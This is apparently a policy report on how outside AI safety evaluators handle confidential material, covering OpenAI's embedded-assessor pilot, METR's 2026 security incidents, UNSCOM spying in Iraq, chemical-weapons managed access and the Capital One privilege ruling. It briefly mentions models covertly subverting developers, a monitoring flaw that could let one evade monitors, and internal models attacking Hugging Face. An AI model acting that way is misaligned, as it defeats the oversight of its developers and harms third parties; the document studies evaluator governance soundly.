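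A third person told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be the same information a company regards as crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic's accidental rewarding of its model's written reasoning is an example of such information. Supervising evaluators in the reading room does not settle who may publish it.

### What testers signed before

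OpenAI's older contracts show how much the new ones changed. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) prints excerpts from OpenAI's agreements with groups that tested its models before release. One defines confidential information to include anything about OpenAI's business, finances, customers, suppliers or technology to which the tester "has or obtains access" through the work, so it covers information the tester wasn't looking for. The tester also had to promise to use the information only for the work, which is the strictest form of purpose limitation.

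The contract also made the tester's own results and the contract's terms confidential, so a tester who thought the conditions were too restrictive was not free to tell readers what they were. Testers needed OpenAI's written approval to publish anything. Results from a model not yet available to the public remained confidential.

The excerpts allow a tester to make disclosures "required by law or court order", as long as the tester tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. They contain no exception for voluntary reports, so a tester who came across false accounts and wanted to tell a regulator would have had to rely on whistleblower law. Another provision ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. Although two years is a very long time in AI, this is a reasonable way to separate trade secrets from information that is merely embarrassing.

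### What each assessor may look at

On November 16 OpenAI announced a pilot with four outside organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. They are Apollo Research, METR, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols under six headings, beginning with scope. Apollo and Transluce have published their own terms.

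| Assessor | What it is to find out | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected released and unreleased models, snapshots taken during training, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR | Whether OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produced misbehaviour that its own tests and monitors missed | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
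| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected internal tests, many transcripts, and documents arguing that the models are safe |
| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal about problems in a training run | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own platform |

(Reinforcement learning is training in which a model tries things and software rewards the attempts that score well.)

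Apollo has the largest assignment, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. METR would choose its own priorities within a single training run, and has a preliminary agreement for another project, which would test OpenAI's monitors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce's staff can ask for more material during the project, but OpenAI decides whether they get it.

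Charnock and colleagues had recommended a more generous rule, under which the company grants every request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tells the evaluator the reason. Transluce instead obtained terms under which it will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is useful because a public report listing many refusals would make a company look bad, even if a single refusal would do it little harm.

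Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its chief executive, chief scientist and head of governance had all signed the September letter, which asked for access comparable to an employee's. They are unlikely to have considered the terms ideal, but the short pilot gives them more access than they had before. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

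Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Accidental discoveries would probably be most common on Slack, so there is a reasonable case for starting without it. The drawback is that evaluators miss discussions of failing safeguards, which staff often have there before anyone writes a report. Access to channels devoted to safety would be a decent compromise, and Brundage and colleagues proposed much the same for their third level of assurance.

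Even with Slack excluded, Transluce may still see sensitive information. It will read a large number of transcripts from training and testing, which may include anything an agent opened during those runs.

### A desk inside OpenAI

The protocols call for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. For Transluce, OpenAI supplies the devices, infrastructure and a temporary workspace, and pays for the computing. Charnock and colleagues see physical control as a major advantage of embedding. A remote evaluator needs login details that could be stolen, whereas one in a locked room on a company machine can see more sensitive material at less risk.

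The arrangement works well for trade secrets and customers' data but badly for evidence against the company itself. An assessor who came across signs of misconduct at OpenAI would be taking notes on a company laptop in a company building, and might need OpenAI's permission to take the notes home.

Charnock and colleagues mention escrowed notes, held by someone else, as a way to stop information from leaving. With a neutral holder, escrow could also protect the assessor. It would assure the company that the notes had not gone to a competitor, and the assessor that nobody had altered or deleted them. The notes would also provide a record if the two later disagreed about what the assessor had seen.

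### Where a disagreement goes

Transluce has agreed to take disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions first to its contact at OpenAI. A dispute can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, through which the OpenAI Foundation's board independently oversees the company. If these steps fail, Transluce may also approach the committee directly. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings.

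This is probably the best clause in the contract. Management can remove a passage from the public report but can't stop the committee from reading it. Management will probably also make fewer frivolous redactions because it knows the committee will compare the two versions.

It is less clear whether the clause covers accidental discoveries. Transluce is to assess OpenAI's alignment tests, so a suspicious revenue entry in a transcript would probably fall outside its findings. A worry about false accounts is also not really a disagreement over access or redaction. A sensible assessor would still take the concern to the committee, which should want to hear it. The contract would be better if it explicitly allowed this, because an assessor who is unsure whether it may report a problem has an incentive to ignore it. Charnock and colleagues also want serious problems to go to a government body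 when nobody inside the company resolves them.

### Conversations with employees

Apollo's contract has the strictest published terms on talking to staff. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, NPR reports. OpenAI said that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list.

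In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo says it cannot publish information based on conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests that the information is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

There is a good argument for this rule. People at lunch exaggerate, misremember and repeat rumours. Even a considered answer may need correcting, as Anthropic's first reply to METR about its training did. Formal confirmation requires someone at the company to check the facts and stand behind them, so a confirmed statement is more useful to readers than an anonymous remark.

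Checking a remark can expose the person who made it. Say an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can look for a gap in the monitoring records, and if it finds one, it no longer needs to rely on her account. If the records are out of scope, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, and OpenAI then knows that somebody told Apollo. If only a few people knew about the monitor, and fewer still were on the approved list, OpenAI could easily work out who it was. After the October dismissals, an engineer in that position might well decide to say nothing.

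Apollo could protect its sources somewhat by asking OpenAI to confirm many facts at once, including some that no employee had mentioned. OpenAI could help by promising in writing not to try to identify who said what. Employees who are not on the list are in a worse position, because Apollo must involve the company before the conversation can go further. This restriction protects OpenAI well against careless disclosures, but it also blocks employees with serious complaints that managers have ignored. An exception for suspected danger or illegality would put very few of OpenAI's trade secrets at risk.

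### Conflicts of interest and cooling-off

OpenAI's protocols require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, and they provide for cooling-off periods. Transluce's terms also require OpenAI's approval for each embedded employee, and they allow OpenAI to screen employees for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems.

An assessor might take OpenAI's secrets to a competitor, or might go easy on OpenAI in the hope of a job or another contract. Banning assessors from joining a competitor addresses only the first risk, while banning them from joining OpenAI protects the honesty of their reports, which benefits the public more than the company.

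Transluce says it will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds large gaps in that standard. By his reading, its check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company, used to consult for it or have a job offer pending. The standard requires evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them, but doesn't expressly bar the competitor from controlling them. Donors to an evaluator can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Disclosure rules also can't remove an evaluator's fear that a harsh report will prevent it from doing another.

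The gap on competitors matters most for secrets, since a rival that controlled an evaluator could get another company's training records in a way that looked lawful. The September letter was stricter and ruled out evaluators that frontier AI companies own or govern. Donors deserve more attention than they usually get, because a donor with shares in several AI companies could profit from an informal remark about how a training run was going, even if no rival saw any code.

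The four assessors also differ in their financial ties to OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment from it. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire looks more like a contractor, because its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety. He also cites a press report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a good sign for Goodfire's independence. But a company that studies OpenAI's models with its own software may use what it learns to improve that software, and a cooling-off period for employees does not prevent that.

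### What they may publish, and when

Apollo plans one report on whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers, and another on tests, internal use and whether anyone would detect such behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI can request the removal of intellectual property and "other non-public information". Goodfire is to publish lessons and findings as the work proceeds.

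These terms are clearly better than the written approval required in the 2025 excerpts, but they fall well short of the letter's five grounds for redaction. "Non-public" barely limits what OpenAI can ask assessors to remove. The main restraint is the assessors' ability to tell readers when a removal mattered.

Transluce agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. This restriction could hide more than any redaction. Charnock and colleagues describe the models that attacked Hugging Face as internal to OpenAI. If METR had worked under this restriction in August, it could not have published much of its report. Companies increasingly use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so the restriction covers the models outsiders know least about. It does protect a real secret, how good the next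 product will be, but OpenAI could protect that by letting Transluce describe dangerous behaviour without naming the model or giving its scores.

OpenAI also wants time to repair problems before readers learn of them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported this as one of seven principles OpenAI published in September. The November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods", a term from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer first. Such a delay makes sense for a flaw like the one METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, since anyone who knew about the variable could have used it to avoid the monitors.

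The delay suits other findings less well. If an assessor discovers that OpenAI has described its safeguards inaccurately, the fix is a corrected statement, and the delay lets the company publish it first and present the mistake as old news. Readers are better served if the assessor reports both the original statement and the correction, as METR did when it kept its criticism of Anthropic's employee survey in print.

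### The right to describe one's own limits

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasizes "meta-transparency". OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, whereas OpenAI's older contract excerpts made the terms themselves confidential. When an evaluator cannot describe its restrictions, its reputation adds credibility to a process that nobody else can judge.

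In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI took the "full scope" of Apollo's work to cover only "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

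Apollo's work has two stages, and the two sides may partly be talking about different ones. Apollo's first report is about training, so narrow access at the start would not by itself break the agreement. But Meinke referred to the full scope. Apollo was also to assess claims about whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them, and it could not do that with access to only one part of one model's training. Based on the published description of the project, Apollo's argument is stronger, unless OpenAI can point to wider access still to come.

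The dispute also affects what counts as an accidental discovery. If the scope covers the whole of a model's development, a worrying transcript from internal use is a finding that Apollo has a clear right to report, but if it covers only part of training, the transcript is something Apollo happened to see and may not have the right to mention. A company that controls how the scope is interpreted therefore has considerable power over publication, even if it redacts nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had made a similar point in September, warning that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings carried little weight.

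Meinke's post at least gave the public a way to find out. Complaining three weeks into a four-month project leaves time to change it, rather than only explaining in the final report why it failed.

### The White House Accord and the FRONTIER Act

OpenAI presents the pilot as part of what it promised under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge, which went further. The Accord is a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29 (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

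A voluntary commitment cannot release an auditor from a confidentiality clause. Auditors who start work under the Accord will be able to publish only what their contracts allow, and the companies will have a large part in writing those contracts. The Accord may give more outsiders access to secret material without giving them any new right to talk about it.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, changes no one's duties unless it becomes law. If it has not passed when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. A short statutory provision could help a lot by requiring assessors to report certain discoveries, such as evidence of serious danger that the company has concealed, to a named authority. Even OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts let a tester disclose what the law requires, so an assessor bound by those terms could make the report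 without breaking the contract or asking the company's permission.

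## Leaks from inspectors: METR's exposed data and the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq

A secret can escape from an evaluator because somebody was careless, or because somebody involved in the evaluation was also working for someone else. METR had two security incidents in 2026 that began with carelessness. The United Nations inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s had the other problem. (The leak that OpenAI alleged against its three dismissed researchers would have run the opposite way, from the company's own staff to outsiders.)

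### How METR keeps companies' secrets

METR described its confidentiality system in February 2026. A written policy sorts information into six levels, from public to "internally siloed", which only people on a given project may see. The policy covers information about AI companies' models and about METR's funding, policy work and relations with those companies. METR puts the level at the start of the names of documents and messaging channels so that staff don't have to remember it. Staff cannot share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

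The most restricted level covers information about unreleased models, including what they can do, when METR is testing them and who made them. Each model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when they both know which model it is, and they call its developer "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can query it or read its output, and they work in a private copy of METR's code. Codenames help if someone overhears a conversation or steals some messages. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, so anyone who learns when playful-panda is coming out will soon know which model it is.

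METR gives new staff one-to-one training in which they practise responding to sensitive questions. This is a good idea, because deflecting a friendly question is much harder than keeping a file locked. METR also logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

The policy lists some easy ways to give a secret away, such as naming a secret project in a calendar entry that appears on the screen outside the meeting room, holding a sensitive discussion behind a thin wall, or forecasting on a public prediction market about something one knows from work. The least obvious is confirming that METR does *not* have access to something. If a reporter asks about four unreleased models, and an employee truthfully says no to three of them and "I can't comment" to the fourth, the reporter can infer that METR has access to the fourth. The only safe response is to decline to comment on all four, so METR must sometimes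 leave a false rumour uncorrected.

For a similar reason, staff should avoid sweeping remarks outside official communication, such as saying that no company has a model close to managing some task. Anyone who knew that the speaker had tested several unreleased models would take the remark as inside information. The public loses the casual impressions that would be most worth hearing, but investors would value those impressions too.

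Accidental discoveries do not fit the system very well. In its account of the two incidents, METR (2026) divides its data into four categories. From least to most sensitive, they are:

1. data it has already published
2. unpublished results and outputs from public models, and keys to those models
3. outputs from private models or with hidden reasoning, and keys to restricted models
4. business secrets, such as architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents

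METR calls this scheme simplified, and the scheme doesn't mention medical records or lawyers' memos. A transcript goes into the second or third category depending on which model wrote it, regardless of its contents. So a transcript in which an agent had opened a company's accounts could rank below a release date. METR could fix this by having anyone who finds something unexpected in a file move the file up a category.

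### A stolen key and a misfiled database

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal rented server, through an app that was open to the internet but required a Google login. The researcher had "vibe-coded" the app, meaning an AI wrote it with little checking. A flaw in the code silently disabled the login, and for several days anyone could get in. An attacker, who had probably found the site by searching public lists of new websites, asked one of the agents for its API key, the password that lets a program use a developer's models.

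Over the next three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of model credits. METR was slow to notice, partly because the developer had given it the credits for free, so there was no bill or spending limit. METR also runs very large tests, and its staff were used to seeing odd error messages about heavy use.

The attacker got the key and the credits, but the key worked only for models that anyone can pay to use. The researcher had no access to sensitive data or restricted models, so the server could not expose them. METR and Calif, its security consultant, found no compromise beyond the one key. The login failed to keep the attacker out, but METR's limits on access kept the damage small. METR has since tightened its rules about putting its passwords and data on personal machines. It also reviews the security of any app a researcher wants to put online, and has added spending alerts to keys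 where it can.

The second incident was potentially more serious. In early May someone tipped METR off that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses in METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up their logins. Around the same time, METR's public website for reading transcripts had a bug. Visitors could query the site's database, and they normally got only public data, but the bug could expose unpublished results too. METR had meant to keep data from restricted models out of that database, but some transcripts from those models had ended up there by mistake.

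As far as METR can tell, nobody took the transcripts. The hackers had tried the query tool in passing, but METR saw no sign that they found the bug. They would also have had to work out which transcripts were sensitive and download them without triggering an error. METR says nothing more sensitive than those transcripts was accessible. Neither incident exposed the companies' business secrets or the keys to restricted models.

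An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. Earlier, after the tip-off, METR had shut down nearly all its public services, including the query tool, but it switched the tool back on a few days later without noticing the bug.

Two safeguards failed, the limit on queries and the rule meant to keep restricted data out of that database. The second failure is more worrying because codenames and confidentiality levels can't protect a file that is in the wrong place. METR now keeps its public websites on systems separate from its internal ones. This should stop a bug in a website from exposing internal data, but it would not stop someone from copying a restricted transcript to the public side. An automatic check on which model wrote each transcript would take little work to add.

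Nearly all of this comes from METR itself, which let several AI companies read its account before publication and made minor wording changes in response. Its belief that nobody took the transcripts depends on its records of database queries. METR has since increased its logging of those queries, which suggests that the earlier records were less complete than it wanted. Still, METR did not have to publish such an embarrassing account, including the detail about switching the tool back on.

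### UNSCOM and American intelligence

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) in 1991 to make sure that Iraq gave up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency handled nuclear weapons. *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (Amorim, 1999) credits UNSCOM with uncovering a biological weapons programme whose full existence Iraq had hidden until 1995, and with supervising or certifying the disposal of over 88,000 chemical munitions. Most of UNSCOM's staff were on loan from national governments, which continued to pay them.

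Iraq kept moving evidence out of the inspectors' way, so UNSCOM began to listen to Iraqi radio traffic. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that in 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial scanners and recorders to pick up the coded messages of Iraq's security forces. Some of these messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming. UNSCOM could not decode them, so couriers took the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States. The results came back too late to catch Iraq hiding evidence, but the inspectors learned from them how the hiding was done.

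The forces that hid the weapons also protected Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so anyone listening for the weapons also heard about his security. Rolf Ekeus, who then led UNSCOM, said he had warned members of the Security Council about this in early 1997. Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had proposed the scanners, told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that when his team found anything about Hussein's personal safety, "we would dump it". But the analysts who had decoded the recordings worked for governments, and they still had in their files whatever Ritter's team threw away in Baghdad.

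In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. New automatic equipment sent the intercepted messages by satellite to the National Security Agency, which decoded them. Washington gave UNSCOM what it considered relevant to the search for weapons and kept the rest, including material that might help to destabilise Hussein's government. It allowed only two people at UNSCOM to see the intercepts: Richard Butler, who had succeeded Ekeus, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer. The agency supplied partial transcripts instead of the complete ones Israel had supplied. Some UNSCOM officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to visit the agency and inspect the raw material.

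Ritter resigned in August 1998 and accused Washington of cutting UNSCOM off from the intelligence. American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for the United States or handed it control of the operation.

*'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that, after newspapers revealed the arrangement in January 1999, American officials called the intelligence a byproduct of the inspectors' mission. This defence has some merit. UN resolutions asked member states to help UNSCOM, and, as the administration pointed out, Iraq had chosen to have the same people guard its weapons and its president.

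However, this excuses only the listening. Washington could have discarded what had nothing to do with weapons, as Ritter says the inspectors did, but chose not to. American officials said the material they kept had been little use against the Iraqi government. Lynch could not establish whether it had helped choose targets when the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, but the bombs did hit several of the organisations under surveillance and the home of the man who ran the concealment effort.

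A worse allegation followed in March. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises a *Washington Post* report that American technicians hid antennas in the equipment they installed to relay pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. The antennas were reportedly meant to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's mandate. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that, according to the *Post*, the technicians were intelligence operatives. The White House would not comment on whether it had kept this from UNSCOM.

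If that report was right, the antennas were installed deliberately, and a rule about what inspectors may do with things they happen to learn would have made no difference. UNSCOM's inspectors had already signed contracts promising never to pass what they found to their governments, but the contracts were of little use once a government was collecting the information with its own equipment.

### What happened to the inspections

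The inspections had already ended when newspapers reported the spying. Iraq banned inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, and the inspectors left just before the December bombing. But the reports made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, because they supported an accusation Hussein had been making for years. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* said the reports might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Butler, whom some Council members had already been criticising, announced in February 1999 that he would not seek another term.

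In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The vote was 11 to none, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. China's representative complained that UNSCOM had misled the Council and acted without its authorisation (UN, 1999). By April 2000 about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, taking much of their knowledge of Iraq with them, and Iraq was still refusing to admit inspectors. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002.

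### Whose staff, and which way the information flows

The UN (2000) plan for UNMOVIC was meant to settle whom the inspectors worked for. The UN would employ and pay most of the staff, and the UN Charter barred them from taking instructions from any government. UNMOVIC would draw extra specialists from a list of people it had trained, and they would get UN contracts when called on. It could accept experts whom a government offered free of charge only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express agreement.

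Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but only through the chairman or a single office, and the flow had to be "one-way only". *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) links this rule to the allegations against UNSCOM. The plan did let UNMOVIC ask governments for clarification and tell them what sort of information it would find useful. Such requests are hard to avoid, but they can reveal information, because an inspector who asks an intelligence agency about a particular warehouse tells the agency something about that warehouse. METR's staff face the same difficulty when someone asks which models they have access to.

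None of these rules would have exposed the hidden antennas, because a technician secretly working for an intelligence agency can sign a UN contract like anyone else. Two less prominent parts of the plan would have helped more. UNMOVIC's own technical division was to install and maintain its equipment, and its own staff were to interpret aerial pictures. Governments have fewer chances to collect information for their own use when an inspectorate depends less on their technicians and analysts.

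### Shrouds and random buildings

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits what inspectors see in the first place. It has been in force since 1997, so its rules were not a response to the reports about UNSCOM. One member state can demand a "challenge inspection" of a site in another. The inspected state must give as much access as it can, but the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* allows it to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This is called managed access. Staff at the site may clear papers off desks, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment. They may also insist that sample tests reveal only whether listed chemicals are present, not what else the factory makes.

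In return, the state must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered is irrelevant. It might lift part of a shroud, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. If it refuses full access, it must try to address the inspectors' concern another way. AI companies' redaction rights usually don't come with a matching duty. For example, OpenAI can remove non-public information from Transluce's report, but the published terms don't require it to show that a removed passage was harmless.

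Managed access also includes random selection, in which the state sets how many buildings the inspectors may enter and the inspectors choose which ones. How well this works depends on how common the problem is. If one of twenty buildings holds banned chemicals and the inspectors may enter five, they have a one in four chance of finding it. An AI evaluator could do better with transcripts. If one transcript in a hundred shows the behaviour in question, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one example, and nobody has to read the rest. But if only one in 100,000 shows it, a sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it.

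The convention also bars nationals of the requesting state and the inspected state from a challenge inspection team. States see the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors and accept or reject them from a general list, before anyone knows who will go where. OpenAI approves each Transluce employee who will work inside it, which gives it some opportunity to keep out people it expects to be difficult. AI companies could instead copy the convention and approve a shared pool of evaluators before anyone is assigned. They could still object to a rival's former engineer but would find it harder to choose a friendly team.

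Inspectors are not supposed to pass on anything they learn by accident. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* forbids the organisation's inspectors to record any incidental information unrelated to the Chemical Weapons Convention. They also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave the organisation.

This rule works well for trade secrets but poorly for evidence of wrongdoing. An inspector who found signs of fraud at a chemical plant could not write them down. That loss is tolerable because states probably would not have opened their factories on other terms, and the convention covers only one kind of weapon. An AI evaluator under the same rule could not record the suspicious revenue entry in the earlier example, or evidence of a serious danger outside the agreed questions. A ban on records should therefore have an exception for suspected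 crimes and serious dangers, with a named person to receive reports of them.

### Matching the remedy to the leak

METR's incidents and UNSCOM's troubles call for mostly different remedies.

| Remedy | Against carelessness and theft | Against divided loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Codenames, confidentiality levels, mock questioning | Good against slips of the tongue and stolen messages | Little use, since the disloyal person knows the code |
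| Project silos | Good, if people put files in the right place | Some use, since each person sees less |
| Separate public systems, spending alerts, query logs | Good | Weak, since an insider's access looks normal |
| Independent pay, no outside instructions, checks on nationality or employer | None | Good against open conflicts of interest, weak against a spy |
| One-way flow of information, own equipment and analysts | Little | Good against helpers with interests of their own |
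| Shrouding and random selection | Good | Good |

Shrouding works against both because an evaluator cannot leak what it never saw. But it only works when the secret can be separated from the evidence. In Iraq the two were in the same radio messages, and in AI they are sometimes in the same training records, as with Anthropic's reward error. In such cases someone has to see the secret, and it matters a great deal who that person works for.

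Governments do not pay AI evaluators' salaries the way they paid those of UNSCOM's inspectors, but evaluators do accept help. The credits stolen from METR were a gift from a company whose models METR uses, and so was the model use in the OpenAI investigation. UNMOVIC's caution about free experts suggests that evaluators should pay for credits and model use themselves, though at these prices a nonprofit would need much richer donors, who may have their own interests.

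Evaluators also rely on AI companies' models to read transcripts, much as UNSCOM relied on foreign agencies to decode its recordings. Running an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machines would be the closest equivalent to UNMOVIC having its own analysts. The best open-weight models are some months behind the frontier, so the evaluator would miss more, but the tradeoff is often worthwhile for a first pass through the most sensitive files.

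## The Capital One breach report: when legal privilege covers an outside assessment

Under American law, a company may lose legal privilege over material just by letting an outside evaluator read it, even if the evaluator never leaks anything. A court can then order the company or the evaluator to give the material to whoever is suing. Some outside assessments are not protected in the first place. After a hacker broke into the systems of the American bank Capital One in 2019, a security firm investigated under the direction of the bank's lawyers, but in 2020 a court ordered the bank to give the firm's report to the customers who were suing it.

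### Two kinds of protection

Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. Friendly (1961), in *United States v. Kovel*, quotes a classic list of its elements. In plainer words, the privilege applies when

- someone seeks legal advice
- from a lawyer who is acting as a lawyer
- in a communication that serves that purpose
- which the client makes in confidence
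- and the client has not since waived the protection.

Copying a lawyer into a discussion of launch dates doesn't make the discussion privileged, because nobody is asking for legal advice. Including an outsider can also defeat the privilege. If an evaluator sits in on a meeting with the lawyers, the client is probably not speaking in confidence, and if the client shows the evaluator the minutes later, it has probably waived the privilege. *In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012) gives the usual reason, which is that a client willing to tell other people would probably have told its lawyer even without the privilege.

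Work-product protection covers material that a party, or someone working for it, prepares because of a lawsuit it expects. A consultant's notes can qualify. An opponent can sometimes get such material by showing that it has a substantial need for it and that finding the equivalent elsewhere would cause "undue hardship", a phrase K&L Gates quotes from the rule. Sharing material with an outsider is less likely to waive work-product protection than attorney-client privilege. Work-product protection is meant to keep one side's preparations from the other, so most courts find a waiver only if the company shows the material to an adversary or makes it much easier for an adversary to get. Showing it to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality usually won't waive the protection, but the outcome is less clear if the evaluator is free to report the company to a regulator.

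A disclosure is still voluntary when the organization agreed to the inspection in advance. MIT gave privileged papers to a Defense Department audit agency and later argued that it had no choice. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* quotes the appeals court's reply that this was MIT's "own voluntary choice", even if MIT made that choice when it became a defence contractor. An AI company that opened its files under the White House Accord would have a weaker argument than MIT's, because the Accord itself is voluntary.

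### How Capital One hired Mandiant

The main account of the case is *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Since 2015, Capital One had had a standing contract with Mandiant, a firm that investigates computer break-ins. In January 2019 the bank paid Mandiant a retainer, which bought 285 hours of work, according to The National Law Review. The bank recorded the retainer as a "business critical" expense. If there was a break-in, Mandiant was to analyse the logs and any malicious software, help with repairs and write a report.

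Capital One confirmed a breach in July 2019 and retained the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton on July 20. Four days later the bank, the law firm and Mandiant signed a new agreement. It had the same services and payment terms as the earlier one, but Mandiant would now take directions from Debevoise and deliver its report to the firm. An addendum added penetration testing, in which Mandiant would try to break into the bank's systems itself. The bank announced the breach on July 29, and the first customer sued the next day. The D&O Diary (2020) reports that the breach eventually led to more than 60 class actions.

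Mandiant finished its report on September 4, and Debevoise passed it to the bank's legal department and board. The report also went to about fifty employees, four financial regulators, the accounting firm Ernst & Young and a general email box, according to Severson & Werson, a law firm that reprints much of the first ruling in the case. The bank did not explain who could open the email box. Capital One paid Mandiant first from the existing retainer and then from its cybersecurity budget. In December it moved the cost to the legal department's budget.

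### Why the court ordered the bank to hand it over

Capital One argued that the report was work product. In that court, a company has to show that a lawsuit was a real likelihood when its consultant wrote the document, and that the consultant would not have written it in essentially the same form without that prospect. Nobody disputed that Capital One expected lawsuits. But John Anderson, the magistrate judge who ruled first, found no evidence that the bank would have gone without Mandiant's report if it had not expected them. Capital One had ordered the same work six months before it discovered the breach.

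Capital One objected that a business report would have focused on repairs, whereas its lawyers needed to know what caused the breach. District Judge Anthony Trenga called this argument "hollow" and upheld the order in June 2020. Legal responsibility depended on facts that Mandiant had already agreed to investigate, and the two contracts described the same services.

Trenga treated the long list of recipients as evidence that the bank had wanted the report for more than litigation, since fifty employees and four regulators presumably did not all need it for a lawsuit. He did not decide whether sharing the report had waived any legal protection. The ruling did not make the report public. The customers' lawyers received it under a protective order, which limits who may see material exchanged in a lawsuit and what they may do with it.

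The bank also complained that the ruling would push companies to stop keeping a security firm on retainer, or to hire an unfamiliar one in the middle of a crisis. Trenga replied that companies could use different firms, different assignments or different teams. In an earlier case, the credit bureau Experian kept a Mandiant report protected. Its outside lawyers had hired Mandiant for work separate from its earlier work for Experian, and they did not give the full report to the team responding to the breach. The retailer Target ran two investigations, an ordinary one and one for its lawyers, and kept the second protected.

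Properly retaining the law firm before the breach and having it hire Mandiant would not necessarily have protected Capital One's report, though the National Law Review suggests it would have. Dominion Dental, an insurer, had signed an agreement with its outside lawyers and Mandiant almost a year before it discovered a breach, and it still had to produce the report. To keep a report privileged, a company needs a separate investigation with its own contract and a legal question to answer, and it needs to limit who reads the report. This is expensive and can harm security, because the engineers who have to repair the system may not get to read the best account of how it failed.

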